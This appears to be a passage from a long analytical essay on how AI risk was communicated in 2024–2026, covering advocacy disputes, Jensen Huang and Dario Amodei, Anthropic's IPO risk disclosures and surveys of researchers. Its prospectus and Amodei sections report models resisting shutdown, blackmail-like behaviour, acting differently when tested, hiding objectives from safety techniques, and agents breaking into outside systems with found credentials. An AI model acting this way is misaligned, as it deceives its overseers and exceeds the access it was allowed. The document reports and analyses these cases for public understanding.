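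In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, someone who works on AI policy in Washington and writes as OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their views make honesty harder for others, a complaint very similar to one she had once made herself. But since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to those who worked with the government, and the accusations of lying and cowardice felt "off" to her. Alfour answered some of his critics in *On lies and liars*. One of them had argued that leaving something out is not a lie, because a witness must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. But courts ask for the whole truth because an omission can deceive a jury as well as a falsehood can, so the example supports most of Alfour's argument.

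Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, revived the complaint in June 2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity and that this might start in as little as three years.

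Soares's other example was SB 1047, which in his summary more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to state openly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that an even milder one might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians had seen the bill as a burden on an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He argued that people notice when a remedy does not match the danger and begin to suspect a hidden motive.

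Soares admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. He offered better evidence from a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, many celebrities did not answer, and most AI researchers and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. The endorsements show that blunt language did not put off the people who gave them, but not that it would get a bill through a legislature, where the private admirers would have had to vote in public.

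Critics challenged Soares on this point in the LessWrong comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. One could not think of anyone who would have switched to supporting SB 1047 if it had been stricter, and certainly not the AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against it. The same critic thought that opinion in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable, and that the dinner showed which beliefs were welcome there, not how boldly people should express them. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his advice to make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. He added that this might be hindsight.

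Another commenter raised a difficulty for people less certain than Soares. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may believe that stopping AI in the wrong way would make matters worse. She cannot honestly tell a senator, as Soares recommends, that the whole enterprise is ridiculous and should stop, so a moderate message may be the candid one for her. The commenter compared her to the Iranian leftists who argued, correctly in a sense, that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. Soares accepted that nobody should feign certainty, but thought that people who disagree about details often forget to mention the alarming things they agree on.

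Both sides were guessing about what works, mostly from anecdotes. Meanwhile, parts of the movement kept to milder messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were paying online creators to make videos about AI, and that the videos did not always discuss the most dire forecasts. Some covered how fast the technology was improving, or existing systems that had behaved unexpectedly. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects since the previous year. It had also gathered labour unions and a conservative think tank behind a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". These allies did not necessarily share the fear of extinction, and might not have backed a declaration that insisted on it.

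### When governments stopped saying "safety"

In early 2025 the word "safety" became a liability with some governments. Britain had opened an AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States had set one up soon after. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said its staff would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. That same week the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In June the American government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with excessive regulation.

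Both governments kept their institutes, which went on testing models. Part of the work continued under the name "security", which ministers found easier to defend because it suggests hackers and hostile states, and governments are expected to spend money on defending against them. "Safety" had come to suggest restrictions on domestic companies. SRI's researchers may have made a similar choice of words when they offered the Air Force an "automaton".

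It is less clear that warnings of extinction caused the change. Officials in both countries complained mainly about regulation and research on bias, and many people who feared extinction had never worked on bias. The new names are better evidence that a warning loses support when a government associates it with political opponents. A researcher who wanted money from such a government had good reason to write about attacks on power stations and leave out other risks.

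### Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang is a prominent critic of warnings about AI risk and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to build advanced AI. In January 2026 he told the No Priors podcast that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with science-fiction stories about the end of the world. TechSpot quotes his argument that when 90% of the messaging is pessimistic, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". He also said it was too simplistic to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. In his view, no company should ask governments for more regulation, because chief executives who ask are "deeply conflicted" and advocating for themselves.

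Huang's claim that warnings discourage investment is the easiest to check, and it does not fit the figures well. Investors had heard warnings of extinction from Altman, Musk and Hinton for years and still made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. They might have invested even more without the warnings, though it is hard to see where the extra money would have come from. Huang's narrower point, that fear reduces spending on making AI safer, seems backwards. Donors funded safety research because they were afraid, and a company has more reason to pay for safeguards if its customers are worried.

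In September Huang went further in an interview with CBS, which Hong (2026) describes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Many reports shortened this claim about the next four years to a denial that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. He accepted that concerns about safety were legitimate, and said that companies should go as fast as they could "but not faster than we should". He did not know the motives of the people making the predictions, but thought that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

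Three days later, on his podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the number was not grounded in science and that a prediction does not become scientific because a scientist makes it. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton had already called such estimates a "wild guess", so the two men agree on this. But Huang's objection also applies to his own figure of 0%, which no experiment supports either. It is a stranger number than 10%, because by Bayes' theorem someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence. Huang probably meant only that the chance was too small to bother with, which is a reasonable opinion about 2030 but still needs an argument.

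Huang also said that the doomsayers' track record was "literally horrible". Predicted dates for powerful AI have often been wrong, as Samuel's and Simon's were. But human survival so far is little evidence of whether forecasts of extinction are reliable, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Huang made a stronger point when he said that alarm can itself do harm, for instance if young people skip college because they expect AI to take every job.

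### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

A week before Huang spoke, Dario Amodei issued the most prominent warning yet from the head of an AI company. In a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that the industry had to slow down the improvement of its models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

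Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out Amodei's reasons. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and people still understood only a tiny fraction of what happened inside the models. OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

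He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which would require the American government to exempt them from competition law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union had once negotiated over missiles. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which, as Infobae points out, lets outsiders watch what the company does but does not slow anything down.

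Critics immediately pointed to the timing, as Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public at a valuation that the Wall Street Journal put at about $2 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the company already had a marketing department called "existential risk". He saw the essay as the latest part of a sales strategy that dated from the company's founding in 2021.

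Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better case because it does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Each proposal suited the company, and Amodei could revise any that stopped suiting it. In Karpf's view, Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

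Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to have those supervisors. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and until then will be careful about whom she offends. If the company's investors pay her a matching salary instead, she depends on them directly. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

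Anthropic promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Carlini would have had better protection under that rule than he had at Google. But the rule only limits what the company may delete, so it does not address Karpf's worry about what evaluators decide not to write.

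Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly supported the essay. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Karpf thought Amodei should have made this kind of sacrifice, but Altman was giving up very little. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor, said that Anthropic would go ahead with its listing because "the market knows how to price risk". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had filed its prospectus by late October.

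Amodei had convinced his competitors, but they could not lawfully coordinate without the government exemption, and the governments whose help he needed were much less receptive. Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

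### Two chief executives and their interests

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use to train larger models, and it would probably sell fewer if those companies agreed to slow down. He had also quarrelled with Amodei about money before either argued about 2030. In May 2025 Anthropic called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, where Nvidia wanted to sell them.

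Amodei's interest is harder to work out, because a slowdown could help or hurt Anthropic. Limits on progress tend to help the leading company stay ahead. Rules that require the testing Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic, and a reputation for caution may appeal to banks and governments. But investors who value a company at $2 trillion expect it to grow quickly, and a chief executive who says that the industry does not understand its own product gives them a reason to hesitate. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, lists as a point in its favour that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic can therefore always describe making money as part of its mission, and this description may be accurate.

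Huang told CBS viewers that the companies calling for a slowdown were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He has a point, since Amodei did want an exemption from competition law. Mowshowitz, who sympathizes with many of Anthropic's aims, also judged that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. But anyone who sincerely wanted a coordinated slowdown would have to ask for the competition-law exemption, because competitors who meet to agree on limits may otherwise be breaking the law.

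Both men say roughly what suits their businesses, so their general opinions are weak evidence. Their most informative statements are the admissions that did their companies no obvious good. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic's models had misbehaved, partly because of faulty training. Huang conceded that safety concerns were legitimate and that AI companies should assign engineers to them. These admissions are compatible. The two men still disagree about whether ordinary engineering and existing law can deal with the problem in time, but that is a narrower disagreement than the headlines suggest.

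### Political advertising

Baum observed in 2018 that people who doubted superintelligence were not running advertising campaigns like the tobacco industry's. Since then the AI industry has begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments and no legal limit on what it may raise or spend on elections. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It supports candidates who favour light national regulation and opposes those who want strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stricter regulation.

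This is far more money than the safety groups had been spending on lobbyists, so part of Baum's observation is out of date. The comparison with tobacco still isn't close, because the tobacco companies paid for messages about the science. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Advertisements against him attacked his earlier work for the data company Palantir. An advertisement like that is meant to defeat a supporter of regulation and doesn't address whether AI is dangerous, so it is not politicised scepticism in Baum's sense.

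The committee has practical reasons to avoid mentioning the dangers of AI in its advertisements. Even denying that AI could be dangerous would bring up the danger, and some of the committee's backers come from companies whose leaders have signed statements about extinction. Creators of videos for the Future of Life Institute sometimes leave extinction out too, presumably because they think their viewers will find it far-fetched.

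## What AI companies tell investors, 2024 to 2026

Political committees can leave the dangers of AI out of their advertisements, but a company that sells shares to the American public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Before its *initial public offering* (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The main part of this filing is the *prospectus*, which describes the business and its finances and must discuss the main factors that make the shares risky.

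SEC staff read draft registration statements and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), may ask a company to substantiate a claim about its business or expand its discussion of a risk. The SEC does not decide whether a company's shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

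Most of the remaining pressure to disclose risks comes from the threat of lawsuits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, or omitted a material fact needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anybody meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

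Leaving out a danger can therefore cost a company far more than listing it. Anthropic eventually sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose it had omitted a danger, and the price fell to $50 when the danger became known. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total, unless the company proved that the price had fallen for some other reason. Even if the chance of this was only one in a thousand, the expected cost would be about $32 million, far more than a lawyer would charge for the afternoon it takes to write a paragraph about the danger.

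Listing a danger may put off buyers, and opponents can quote it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A published warning makes it harder for a company to argue that it didn't know about the danger. A warning also gives less protection if it describes something that has already happened as merely possible, because American courts have found that such statements can mislead.

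The SEC has been more concerned about companies that claim too much. Since 2024 it has brought cases over *AI washing*, which means exaggerating to investors how much AI a business uses or what the AI can do. A hypothetical firm might tell investors that its household robot works by itself when an employee controls it from another room. That is a false statement about the present, and anyone who saw the employee could disprove it. A warning can exaggerate a product's abilities with much less legal risk. If the same firm warned that its robots might soon become too clever to control, investors could conclude that the robots were already very clever, but nobody could prove the warning false.

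These duties fall mainly on companies that sell shares to the public. Figure AI's former head of product safety accuses the company of gutting a safety plan that investors had seen, but Figure AI is private and has not had to publish a prospectus.

### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) said that causing the end of civilization would be "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how the lawyers would handle it. Reuters and the Financial Times had seen a draft by the end of that month. According to Eastern Eye, it had 261 pages, with about 80 on risk factors and 48 on the business.

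Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. That is about 28%, down from 31% in the September draft. When SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, went public in June, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, or about 15% at most.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of how dangerous its technology is, though. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares how many words technology companies have written about risk factors. Anthropic wrote 69,800 and Meta only 15,600, but Quantinuum wrote 50,400, and few people expect its quantum computers to threaten humanity. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, running short of chips from Taiwan or depending on a few large customers.

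In its IPO filing, Anthropic gave investors unusual warnings about its own product. It wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that models might resist being shut down and might produce "behaviour resembling blackmail", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

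In the September draft, Anthropic also said that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the October filing, Anthropic said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were following human intentions might decline.

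Finally, Anthropic described the risks of using AI to build AI. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to the next one, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Progress might also become too fast for Anthropic to evaluate new models properly. These risks make one another worse. If a model can hide its objectives from the tests and also helps to write them, the company is relying on work that it cannot fully check. Anthropic's warnings contrast with Arthur Samuel's reassurance to Fortune's readers in 1964 that machines would design better machines only after people understood how.

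Because a risk factor is a danger to the business, Anthropic had to explain how each harm would affect its shareholders. It discussed whether its models might be sentient and listed "digital slavery" as a commercial risk, since governments might restrict how the company uses models that can suffer. It also warned that a catastrophe might be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover, in which case investors would own a company facing claims it was not fully insured against.

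### The founders' letter

The prospectus opens with a letter from Anthropic's seven founders, who discuss the same dangers in a very different tone. They write that they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and that AI could help cure diseases and raise productivity in every part of the economy. Hindustan Times (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company" and interprets it as suggesting that Anthropic is the best company to deal with the risks.

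The letter and the risk factors support each other as a sales pitch. If AI is dangerous and somebody will build it anyway, a careful company is worth owning, so each danger in the risk factors becomes a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals. In the September draft, the company said it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but it also said that the financial returns on safety research were uncertain. Both statements can be true, but an investor who reads only the first would expect safety to be profitable.

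*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's filing. That purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic stated elsewhere that it "cannot assure" investors of achieving it. Prospectuses routinely include such disclaimers, usually about profits, but this one is about whether the product will be good for humanity.

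The founders' passage about their work for governments is harder to reconcile with their warnings. They named four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments. They feared that the last could include AI surveillance states. But Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) points out that a page earlier they had advertised their work for American and allied governments, including on "intelligence collection". The founders said they would work with free societies as a counterweight to authoritarian ones. This addresses the danger from foreign dictatorships but not the danger that an elected government might use the same tools on its own citizens. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, elsewhere in the prospectus, addresses that danger more directly.

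In a video for investors, Amodei put the benefits first. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if people did it right. He also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully. The video is consistent with the prospectus, but on its own it gives a much more optimistic impression.

### Candour, routine or advertisement

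Commentators disagreed about why Anthropic had written so much about danger. Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Critics had already accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous.

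The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made the opposite complaint, that the company had played down the danger. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and he noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording partly supports him. In the passage IBTimes UK quotes, Anthropic said that concerns had been raised "both within our organization" and by others, but not that it feared a catastrophe itself. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, while the word "could" in a prospectus can also describe a far smaller risk.

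Standard legal practice explains most of the 93 pages, but it explains the warning of extinction less well, since extinction would leave no investors to sue. Lawyers had another reason to include that warning, because Amodei had talked about extinction in public for years. If Anthropic's prospectus had omitted it and a smaller disaster had followed, investors could have complained that he had hidden from them a risk he described to everyone else.

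SpaceX sold shares under the same law, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also warned about AI. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors, so the law does not seem to have forced every AI developer to write this way. SpaceX is an imperfect comparison, since it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and AI makes up less of what its shareholders are buying.

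The State of AI, a small news site, argues that a warning in a prospectus means more than earlier warnings because the company can be held liable for it. Liability makes factual claims more credible, but it does much less for predictions. Anthropic could be sued for inventing an incident, but it would be almost impossible to show that AI could not pose an existential risk. The best evidence of candour is therefore a statement that somebody could prove false and that a company selling shares would rather leave out.

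Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A bank choosing an AI system would not want one that breaks into other people's computers, though the incident may also suggest that the product is powerful. Anthropic had already told the public about such incidents, and omitting them from the prospectus would have been reckless, so their inclusion reflects good legal advice at least as much as openness.

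The September draft included a less flattering figure. During a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing capacity that Anthropic devoted to AI research. The company might have chosen an unusual week, and some safety work needs little computing. But a company that only wanted to advertise its caution would be unlikely to have volunteered such a small number. Investors and critics can also compare the figure with later years, which they couldn't do with a general statement about the importance of safety.

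Commitments that cost money are even better evidence of a company's sincerity. Anthropic bars customers from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and stated in the filing that this had cost it revenue. After it refused to drop the limits in February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those two uses and was not just advertising, though it doesn't show how seriously the company takes the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's revenue still grew, to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

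Anthropic has promised $200 million to study AI's effects on the economy and society, equal to about 0.6% of those nine months' revenue.

Anthropic's largest spending commitments encourage it to develop models faster. In an amended filing of 2 November, the company reported about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Some contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and it would still owe most of the money if it delayed its models for a year.

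thezvi also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. By his reading, the company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. So the process that could outrun Anthropic's safety work, according to the risk factors, is also how it intends to make money. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, described this to CBS News as asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

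The SEC's letters to the company should later give some evidence of whether its disclosures were legal routine. The SEC normally publishes such letters, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the November amendment contained new text on AI safety. If the letters show that SEC staff asked for this text, the company deserves less credit for volunteering it. If staff did not ask, the company or its lawyers decided to add it.

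### What investors did

Investors bought the shares eagerly. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. It then increased the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million and sold them at $83, raising $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls this a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

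This counts against Jensen Huang's claim that warnings deter investment, but doesn't refute it. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and others could still receive. In August, some backers had hoped for $2 trillion or more. The 93 pages of warnings may explain part of the difference, but nobody can tell from the price alone, because technology shares had also fallen since early October and Anthropic had made an operating loss in the third quarter after a profit in the second.

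The sale also does not show that investors disbelieved the warning of extinction. Suppose an investor can buy Anthropic shares, which she expects to gain 20% if civilization survives, or bonds, which will gain 5%. If everybody dies, both are worthless. Ignoring the ordinary risk of losing money on the shares, they are the better choice whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 25%. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's own bonds. If she believes the warning, she might spend her savings now or campaign for regulation, but she has no reason to prefer the bonds.

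A disaster too small to threaten humanity could still ruin Anthropic and leave other companies standing. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, who thought investors should ask what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. The disclosures about unauthorised access and missing insurance were more useful to investors than the sentence about the risk to humanity, though newspapers gave that sentence more attention.

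Shareholders who are alarmed, or who find Anthropic too cautious, have little power over its decisions. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust meant to protect the company's public purpose elects four of the seven directors. This could help Anthropic resist investors who want it to release models sooner, but it also means that public shareholders cannot make the founders keep their promises.

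On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This goes further than the prospectus as thezvi reads it, and Amodei said it after investors had agreed to buy. Under the promise, Anthropic itself decides when it is confident enough. If it holds back a finished model for months while a competitor sells one, that will be much better evidence of sincerity than anything in the filing.

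OpenAI's filing could provide the best comparison with Anthropic's, because the two companies have similar products and legal duties but different lawyers. If OpenAI's lawyers produce nearly the same warnings, Anthropic's will look more routine. OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June, before Altman put off the listing, but the public cannot read it. If OpenAI revives its plan, it will have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

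## What surveys and experiments show about reassuring and alarming messages

A company's lawyers control what its prospectus says, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Those beliefs help in judging both reassurances and warnings. A researcher who tells a newspaper that AI is under control misleads its readers if she privately doubts it or if the evidence is against her. Evidence about future AI is thin, so campaigners and sceptics often cite researchers' opinions instead. Several groups have tried to find out what researchers think.

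### What worries researchers

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a questionnaire to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, about 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

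One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human aims) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
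| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues round the figure for existential risk to 3% and call it a corrective to the emphasis on speculative dangers. The figure is small partly because they divided the answers into many narrow categories. Even malicious use, the most common worry, accounted for only about one answer in ten. They also put some closely related answers in other categories, such as "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which they filed under safety. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that a larger group than the 3% worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment to existential risk gives at most 12%, and less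 if some answers fell into two of these categories, so even on this broadest count about seven answers in eight were about something else.

Gates, a researcher with a very different outlook, had heard similar answers in early 2022. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* describes Gates's interviews with 86 machine-learning researchers. Gates was worried about existential risk but left it out of the invitations to avoid attracting only people who shared the concern. When asked about the risks of AI, the researchers mentioned bias, privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses and misuse.

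O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms from a list. They differed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year after the public did.

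These results suggest that many researchers who sound optimistic in public are saying what they think. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. Their employers' interests may have influenced them, or optimists may be more likely to take jobs in companies. Across the whole sample, researchers were much keener on government money for healthcare and education than for military AI, so some who write proposals for defence agencies may not share their funders' enthusiasm.

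### Three per cent and five per cent

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5%, meaning that half of them gave that figure or more.

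The median probability of 5% is compatible with the 3% who named existential risk as their main worry, because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with false stories. She would put the probability of extinction at 5% but name misinformation as her main worry, because she expects it to happen. If 97 researchers in a hundred answered as she does and the other three named extinction, 3% would name existential risk as their main worry and the median probability would still be 5%.

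Her answers are consistent but a little odd. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, which is more harm than almost any number of false stories would do. Someone who ranked worries by probability times harm would name extinction. Most people don't worry this way, and a remote possibility may trouble them less than something they read about every week. Some may also not fully believe the 5% they wrote down.

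In late 2025, MIT researchers convened a panel of 272 experts, whose answers followed the same pattern. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very severe damage to democracy or privacy. Yet when they named their top three concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. For almost every risk on the list, then, most of the panel thought it serious but left it out of their top three.

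AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave large figures, and 26% of respondents put the chance at one in four or more.

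The median doubled in a year, but opinion may have changed much less. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median would have been lower if a couple of dozen of them had written 5%. Between a third and a half had already given more than 10% in 2023, depending on the question, according to an AI Impacts post quoted by DailyAI.

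### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, who has said that safety groups get their money by convincing donors of existential risk, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said that many questions took the perspective of people who already expected doom. Some asked respondents to assume that researchers would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which can greatly raise the estimates they give. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of such a machine, and a 10% chance that it causes extinction if it arrives, her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, but she would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine is built.

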